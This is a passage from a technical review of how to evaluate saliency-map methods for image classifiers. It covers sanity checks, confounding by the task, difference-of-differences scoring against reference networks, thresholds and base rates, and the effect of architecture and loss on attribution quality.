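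Researchers have since applied these checks to other kinds of network. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applies both to networks that locate objects in a picture. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) randomises the weights of a transformer, finds little similarity between the maps from before and after, and takes this as a sign that the highlighted regions are the ones the model uses. This conclusion is too strong, because a method that returned different random noise for every network would also pass the check.

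### Whether the task decides the result

A failed check can be misleading too. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that an MNIST image contains nothing but a digit. A trained network should use the digit, so a correct map marks it. A network with random weights may also respond mainly to the digit, and the two maps then look alike even if the saliency method is faithful to both networks. Many ImageNet photographs, with a single object in the middle, could have the same effect.

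They describe this as confounding. The task determines both what the trained network learns and which images the evaluator uses, so the effect of the weights on the map becomes mixed up with the choice of images. Their remedy is to consider several tasks in which the same image could occur. If $M(f,x)$ is the map for network $f$ and image $x$, $f_t$ a network trained on task $t$ and $f_0$ one with random weights, the effect of training on the map is

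$$\Lambda(x)=\sum_t \big[M(f_t,x)-M(f_0,x)\big]\Pr(t\mid x)$$

The original check uses only ordinary tasks, such as recognising digits. Yona and Greenfeld added a task in which half of the images have part of the digit deleted and the network must detect whether anything is missing. If both tasks are equally common, a complete digit comes from the ordinary task with probability 2/3, because only half of the digits in the new task are complete. Suppose the maps differ at one pixel by 0 in the ordinary task and by 0.6 in the new one. Then $\Lambda=\tfrac23\cdot 0+\tfrac13\cdot 0.6=0.2$, so the method's output does depend on training.

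This is what they found for guided backpropagation. For the same complete digit, its map changed clearly when the network had learned to detect deletions. They then built tasks with two objects, in which the correct map should differ from a random network's map:

- In one set of images, a rectangle, a circle or nothing accompanied a digit. One network learned to name the digit and another to name the addition, each with 99% accuracy.
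- In another, two small photographs appeared together, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the one from the first group of classes determined the label. A pretrained ResNet18 reached about 77% accuracy after further training.

In both experiments, guided backpropagation and the vanilla gradient marked the relevant object, while a random network's maps marked both objects. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the check gives no reason to prefer one method over the other. They accept that a useful map must depend on the network, but suspect that this requirement is too weak to rank methods.

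For the pairs of photographs, the pretrained ResNet18's maps highlighted both photographs before the additional training and only the relevant one afterwards. This suggests that a pretrained network can lose its response to an irrelevant object when that object appears often in the new training data but doesn't help with the new task. The result doesn't show what happens to a cue that is absent from the new training data.

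Under this criticism, similar maps from the biased and reference networks count against a method only if the correct maps differ. On an X-ray without the tag, both networks may rely on the hand, so nearly identical maps would be correct. An image with the tag is a better test if the networks have passed the behavioural checks. Shuffled labels have the same weakness as random weights on MNIST, because the digit is the only thing in the image that a network can use, even to memorise wrong labels.

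The criticism does not show that guided backpropagation is reliable, however. Yona and Greenfeld judged the maps by eye, and a map can highlight the right object more than before while still depending too little on the network. Yang and Kim's images also contain two objects of interest, the pasted object and the scene, and the correct maps for the two classifiers should differ. In Yang and Kim's tests on ResNet50, guided backpropagation separated the two classifiers much less clearly than Grad-CAM did. Li and colleagues found that its maps changed much more on VGG16, so the architecture may matter as much as the task.

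Yona and Greenfeld know which maps are correct in their two-object tasks because a network can reach high accuracy only by using one object and ignoring the other. This argument is weaker for the photographs, where accuracy was 77%, than for the digits. It does not apply to most biased training data, in which the object and the cue both predict the label and a network can be perfectly accurate using either or both. Zhou and colleagues assigned labels to their bird pictures at random before adding the cue, so the network could not use the bird to predict the label.

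## Telling a poor saliency method from a network without the bias

If a saliency map does not highlight the context, either the network does not rely on the context or the method fails to show that it does. Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024) describe this problem in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*. They discuss a test that arranges four photographs in a square and measures how much of the saliency for a class falls on the photographs of that class. A low score can come from a good network with an unfaithful method, or from a bad network with a faithful one. They therefore interpret saliency scores together with the network's accuracy.

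Accuracy alone cannot show whether a network has a context bias, because a biased network can be highly accurate as long as the cue is present. The test with four photographs cannot show this either. Fresz and colleagues point out that if every photograph of a class has a background that no other class shares, a map that marks this background gets a good score. A behavioural check is needed to show whether the network uses the background.

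### Four possible outcomes

Evaluators can apply several saliency methods to several networks, some of which the check has shown to rely on the cue. Each combination of a network and a method then has one of four outcomes:

| | The map marks the cue | The map leaves the cue unmarked |
|---|---|---|
| The check finds that the network relies on the cue | Hit | Miss |
| The check finds no reliance on the cue | False alarm | Correct silence |

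If one method misses a cue that other methods mark in the same biased network, the method is probably at fault. However, the other methods may mark that cue in every network, so they need testing on a reference network too. If every method misses the cue in a network that relies on it, the methods may share a weakness, or the cue may be impossible to single out in a heatmap.

The check for bias and the saliency map must concern the same cue. Suppose a network ignores a hospital tag but uses the dark border of the X-ray. The check for the tag finds nothing, and an accurate map marks the border. It would be wrong to call the map a false alarm, because nobody has tested whether the network uses the border.

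An invented example shows what goes wrong without the check. Evaluators train 100 networks on data with a planted cue, and 60 of them learn it. Each of two methods marks the cue in 50 networks:

| | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Correct silences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 50 | 10 | 0 | 40 |
| Method B | 30 | 30 | 20 | 20 |

Method A marks the cue in 83% of the biased networks and in none of the others. Method B marks it in half of the biased networks and half of the others, so its maps contain no information about the bias. Evaluators who assumed that all 100 networks were biased would give both methods the same success rate, 50%.

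### Subtracting twice

Most saliency methods return a score, and evaluators must decide how high it has to be to count as marking the context. Take another invented example, with the average context saliency from one method:

| | Class paired with the cue | Other classes |
|---|---|---|
| Biased network | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Reference network | 0.12 | 0.10 |

Let $S_{b,j}$ be the score in the biased network for the class with the cue, $S_{b,o}$ its score for the other classes, and $S_{r,j}$ and $S_{r,o}$ the same scores in the reference network. The difference of differences is

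$$D=(S_{b,j}-S_{b,o})-(S_{r,j}-S_{r,o})=(0.30-0.10)-(0.12-0.10)=0.18$$

The subtraction inside each bracket removes the saliency that the method gives the context in that network regardless of class, which is 0.10 here. A method with blurry maps, for example, gives the context some saliency for every class because the marked area spills over the object's edge.

Subtracting the second bracket removes effects specific to the class. A thin or hard-to-recognise object may have more saliency around it even in a network trained without the cue. In the example, this effect accounts for 0.02.

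Someone with only one network can calculate the first bracket but not the second. Hoyer and colleagues consider it an advantage that their method can detect a bias this way, without unbiased test data. In the example, using the first bracket alone gives 0.20, which is nearly right. But if the reference network had scored 0.27 for the class with the cue, the first bracket would still be 0.20, and only 0.03 of it would be due to the bias.

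Comparing the two networks on the biased class alone has the opposite weakness. The difference, $0.30-0.12=0.18$, matches $D$ here only because both networks have the same general level of context saliency. If the reference network had a different architecture that raised all its context saliency by 0.10, its scores would be 0.22 and 0.20. The simple difference would then shrink to 0.08, while $D$ would remain 0.18. Yang and Kim's model contrast score makes only the simple comparison, although it rescales the maps first.

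$D$ is correct only if the bias doesn't affect the other classes. The absence of the cue can be evidence for those classes, so a biased network may also use the context for them. If this raises their context saliency by 0.03, the first bracket removes that 0.03 as if it were part of the general level, and $D$ understates the effect on the biased class by 0.03.

Suppose a second method scores 0.45 for the biased class in the biased network and 0.40 in the reference network. Nearly all of the 0.45 is present without the bias, and if the method's level for the other classes is the same in both networks, its $D$ is only 0.05. A user might still take its map of the biased network as better evidence of bias than the first method's map, because it marks the context more strongly. Guided backpropagation showed a similar pattern with hospital tags, where its maps resembled a lone tag the most in both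 biased and reference networks.

A small difference can still be reliable. Suppose the scores of retrained networks vary with a standard deviation of 0.06 under the first method and 0.01 under the second. The bias then shifts the first score by three standard deviations and the second by five. A program given the normal range of scores would separate the networks better with the second method, but a person looking at two heatmaps would hardly see the difference between 0.40 and 0.45. The better method therefore depends on whether a person or a program will read the maps.

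### Thresholds

Someone with a single network has to choose a score above which to suspect a bias. With the first method, a threshold of 0.20 separates the biased class from everything else. With the second, that threshold would also flag the reference network, so it would have to be between 0.40 and 0.45 instead. Evaluators should set the threshold on one group of networks and count hits and false alarms on another. Otherwise they can pick a value that fits chance differences between a few training runs.

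They can also avoid choosing a threshold by calculating how often a randomly chosen biased network scores higher than a randomly chosen reference network. This is a fair way to compare methods, but a user who gets a score of 0.25 still won't know what to do with it.

A threshold that works in an experiment may produce mostly false alarms in practice if biased networks are rarer there. Suppose a method flags 90% of biased networks and 10% of unbiased ones. If half the networks in the experiment are biased, 90% of its alarms are correct. If 50 of 1,000 networks in use are biased, the method flags 45 of them along with 95 unbiased ones, so only 32% of its alarms are correct.

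The behavioural check also uses thresholds. Adebayo and colleagues left out networks whose spurious score was neither low nor very high, which makes hits and misses easy to define. But a method that separates the extremes may fail on a network that relies on the cue only some of the time, and such networks may well be common.

### Rescaling

Like the model contrast score, $D$ depends on a method's units. Dividing $D$ by the standard deviation among reference networks, as in the comparison of 0.06 and 0.01, removes this dependence.

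$D$ can be misleading if the two networks produce maps on different scales. Suppose the context saliency is 0.30 for the biased class and 0.10 for the others in the biased network, and 0.12 and 0.04 in the reference network. Then $D$ is $0.20-0.08=0.12$, which looks like a bias. But in both networks, the biased class has three times as much context saliency as the others. The biased network may simply respond more steeply to every change in the image, which would multiply all its gradients by 2.5.

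Dividing context saliency by each map's total would remove such a factor but, like Yang and Kim's rescaling, could also hide a real difference in strength. Evaluators can report results with and without rescaling. If a method separates biased from reference networks in only one version, the result depends on an assumption about which differences in strength are meaningful.

### Ranking methods by correlation with the check

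With several networks that rely on the cue to different degrees, evaluators can correlate each method's score with the result of the behavioural check, as Yang and Kim did. In this invented series, the loss is the fall in accuracy, in percentage points, when the cue is missing:

| Loss without the cue | First method | Second method |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.18 | 0.41 |
| 8 | 0.20 | 0.42 |
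| 20 | 0.30 | 0.45 |

The correlation is 0.99 for the first method and 1.00 for the second, so the second ranks higher. A correlation ignores the general level of a score and the size of its changes. This makes methods with different units comparable, but it hides that the second method assigns high scores to the context even in a network that does not need it. A ranking by correlation should therefore come with the scores for the reference network.

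How well a network is trained may also affect both columns. In *Benchmarking the Influence of Pre-training on Explanation Performance in MR Image Classification*, Oliveira, Clark and colleagues (2023) found that saliency maps located artificial brain lesions better in networks that classified the lesions more accurately. If the better-trained networks in a series both depended less on the cue and had cleaner maps, context saliency would rise with the loss of accuracy even if the method did not respond to the cue at all. Comparing networks with similar accuracy on ordinary test images reduces this risk.

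### The same lesions on different backgrounds

The network determines what a correct saliency map looks like. It can also affect how close the actual map comes to being correct, because a method may work well on one network and badly on another. So far, we have attributed that closeness to the method alone.

Budding, Eitel and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating saliency methods on artificial data with different background types*, placed the same lesions on two kinds of background. They trained networks with the same architecture to tell images with two small round lesions from images without any. In one dataset, the background was a slice from a brain scan. In the other, it was Perlin noise, a computer-generated pattern that resembles clouds, cut to the outline of a brain. For each background, they trained three networks on 42,000 images and computed saliency maps for the most accurate one.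 Average accuracy was 98.3% on noise and 94.2% on brain scans.

They compared eight saliency methods on 200 images with lesions. The vanilla gradient found the lesions relatively well on both brain scans and noise. The basic version of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) did well on brain scans but less well on noise. PatternNet, which estimates from data what signal each unit of a network responds to, did better on noise. Several methods, including guided backpropagation, mostly reproduced the background. Someone who tested LRP and PatternNet on only one of these datasets could choose the worse method for the other.

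The choice of score also mattered. Almost all the methods scored well on how often a lesion pixel ranks above a background pixel, but Budding and colleagues consider this measure too lenient here. Two circular lesions 10 pixels wide cover about 160 of the image's 26,880 pixels. If every lesion pixel ranked above 95% of the background, the measure would be at least 0.95, even though more than 1,300 background pixels could rank above the lesions.

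The difference between backgrounds may not come only from the quality of the saliency methods, because each background had its own network and the two networks may have learned to find lesions differently. On brain scans, some methods marked spots as lesions in images that had none. These may be false alarms, but a network trained to detect lesions could also respond to normal tissue that resembles them, in which case the maps would be accurate. Budding and colleagues did not test this by altering the marked spots. They also used only one network per background for the maps, so some of the difference may come from variation between training runs.

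### Networks with the same accuracy and different maps

Oliveira and colleagues, whose team includes the researchers who ran the earlier lesion study, varied how the network was trained and kept the images the same. The task was to tell round lesions from irregular ones on brain scans. They started with VGG-16 networks trained either on ImageNet photographs or to recognise a person's sex from brain scans, then retrained different numbers of layers on the lesions. They scored each saliency map by the share of its brightest pixels that lay on a lesion, which amounts to relevance rank accuracy.

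The ImageNet networks classified the lesions more accurately. But when Oliveira and colleagues compared networks with similar accuracy, every method produced better maps for those first trained on brain scans. ImageNet training degraded deconvolution's maps the most, and they sometimes showed a regular grid over the whole brain.

The networks may have used different pixels even though they were equally accurate. The lesions are partly transparent, so the tissue around them can help a network estimate how much of a pixel's brightness comes from the lesion. Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge that networks may use the background this way, but they count any saliency there as an error. If the ImageNet networks used the background more, their maps were more accurate than the scores suggest. Replacing the tissue around a lesion and measuring the change in the prediction would help show whether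 they did.

### Maps of blurred and tinted images

Saliency can also move when the image changes and the network stays the same. In *Debiased-CAM to mitigate image perturbations with faithful visual explanations of machine learning*, Zhang, Dimiccoli and Lim (2022) trained networks on clean photographs and computed Grad-CAM maps as they blurred the images, shifted their colours or changed day to night. They call these distortions "bias", which is unrelated to context bias. The more they distorted an image, the less its map correlated with the map of the clean original. In one example, the map for "fish" highlighted a man instead of the fish.

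Further training on distorted images did not reliably restore the maps. With tinted images, it left the network's performance about the same but made the maps agree even less with those of the clean images. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained another network to match the clean maps as well as the correct labels. If $L_y$ is the error in the labels, $M$ the new network's map of the distorted image and $\tilde M$ the original network's map of the clean one, the training minimises

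$$L=L_y+\omega\,L_M(\tilde M,M)$$

where $L_M$ is the mean squared difference between the maps and $\omega$ its weight. This improved both the predictions and the agreement between the maps. In a study with 32 participants, people rated how truthful the maps of blurred images were on a scale from 1 to 10. The new network's maps averaged between 6.0 and 7.2, depending on the blur, and the original network's between 3.1 and 5.0. Maps computed from the clean images averaged 7.8.

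These results do not show that Grad-CAM fails on blurred images. Zhang and colleagues say that the changed map represents what is important to the network in the distorted image. A network may well rely on the man when the fish is blurred beyond recognition, and a map that marks him would then be accurate. The participants compared the maps with what they thought a map for "fish" should show, so they would have rated such a map as untruthful even if it was accurate. Blurring the man further and leaving the fish unchanged would show whether he affected the prediction.

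The remedy makes it harder to tell whether the saliency method or the network is responsible for what a map shows. It assumes that the clean map is correct, but if the original network recognised fish by the water, the clean map should mark the water, and the new network would learn to produce the same map. The training also rewards the network directly for how its map looks. The better predictions suggest that the network did learn more suitable features, but a map that leaves the context unmarked is still weaker evidence that the network ignores the context than the same map from a network trained only on labels. A behavioural check is therefore more important here.

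### Identical predictions with different maps

In each of these experiments, the maps might differ because the networks relied on different things. *How to Probe* (Gairola, Böhle and colleagues, 2025) rules this out in one case by constructing two networks that give the same predictions for every possible image but have very different maps.

Most classifiers turn their class scores into probabilities with the softmax function. If $a$ is the list of features that the earlier layers extract from an image and $w_c$ the final layer's weights for class $c$, the probability of class $c$ is

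$$p_c=\frac{\exp(w_c^\top a)}{\sum_k\exp(w_k^\top a)}=\frac{\exp\big((w_c+v)^\top a\big)}{\sum_k\exp\big((w_k+v)^\top a\big)}$$

for any list of numbers $v$. Adding the same $v$ to the weights of every class raises or lowers all the class scores by the same amount, which cancels in the fraction.

Take a photograph of a cat on grass and a network with two features, one for the cat's face and one for the grass, both equal to 1. The two versions of the final layer below differ by $v=(0,3)$:

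| | Weights for "cat" (face, grass) | Weights for "dog" (face, grass) | Class scores (cat, dog) | Probability of "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 2, 0 | 0, 0 | 2, 0 | 0.88 |
| Version 2 | 2, 3 | 0, 3 | 5, 3 | 0.88 |

A method such as LRP attributes none of the score for "cat" to the grass in version 1 and 60% of it in version 2. Removing the grass leaves the probability at 0.88 in both. No behavioural check based on predictions can tell the versions apart, so the outcome table lists a correct silence for version 1 and a false alarm for version 2. LRP divided the score correctly in both versions. The false alarm comes from explaining the score for "cat" alone, when the prediction depends on how much higher it is than the score for "dog". The grass adds equally to both scores, so it cancels in the difference between them.

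The first subtraction in $D$ can remove the same error. In version 2, the grass adds 3 to the score for every class, so this 3 becomes part of the general level if the images of the other classes contain as much grass. This works only with unscaled maps, because dividing each map by its total would turn the 3 into a different value in each map.

Gairola and colleagues demonstrated the effect with a grid of photographs from different classes, measuring how much of the positive saliency for a class fell on its own photograph. For two equivalent networks, the share was 65.7% in one and 11.9% in the other. They then tested whether ordinary training also produces such differences. They kept all the earlier layers fixed and trained only the final layer, either with the usual cross-entropy loss, which uses the softmax, or with binary cross-entropy, which treats each class as a separate yes-or-no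 question. Binary cross-entropy penalises a high score for an absent class, so adding the same amount to every score no longer goes unpunished. With LRP, the average shares for ResNet-50 were:

| Training of the earlier layers | Final layer with cross-entropy | Final layer with binary cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP (images with text) | 19% | 51% |
| BYOL (images only) | 48% | 66% |
| MoCov2 (images only) | 50% | 80% |
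| DINO (images only) | 52% | 92% |

Integrated gradients and LIME also improved. Grad-CAM and gradient × input did not improve consistently on ordinary networks, so the choice of loss could determine whether LRP or Grad-CAM performs better.

Unlike the constructed pair, the networks trained with the two losses are not equivalent. Some of the gain may come from final layers that rely on different features, and the grid test cannot separate this from a change in the maps alone. The test also counts saliency anywhere in the correct photograph, including its background, so a high share does not show that a method would reveal context bias.

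### What a method's score describes

A saliency method's score also depends on the network, which affects both what a correct map looks like and how close the method comes to it. *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2024) evaluated 23 methods with a test designed to allow comparisons between networks, and found that changes in network design consistently changed the quality of the maps.

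The ranking of methods can vary even between images. Fresz and colleagues measured how well the rankings from different images agreed, using a coefficient that is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for random rankings. When they ranked all their methods by the share of positive saliency on the right photographs, agreement for ResNet50 was 0.88 with cats and sports cars and 0.71 with all ImageNet classes. Agreement for VGG11 stayed below 0.6. They conclude that one has to evaluate the combination of dataset, network and method. Gevaert and colleagues reached a similar conclusion after testing on eight datasets and recommend a separate benchmark for each use.

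A score therefore describes how a method with particular settings performs on one class of networks and one class of cues. Grid Saliency's localisation score of more than 0.9 applies to U-Nets and textures that fill half the background. More random seeds would make the score more precise but would not show whether it holds for small tags or image classifiers. To show that, evaluators would have to vary the kind of cue and the kind of network, and count each kind as one observation however many images they used.

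The more closely a user's network resembles the tested ones in architecture, earlier training and loss, and the cue she suspects resembles the planted one, the more she can rely on a published score. If they differ, she can first test the method on networks of her own with a planted cue, as Zhou and colleagues advise, and add reference networks to count false alarms.
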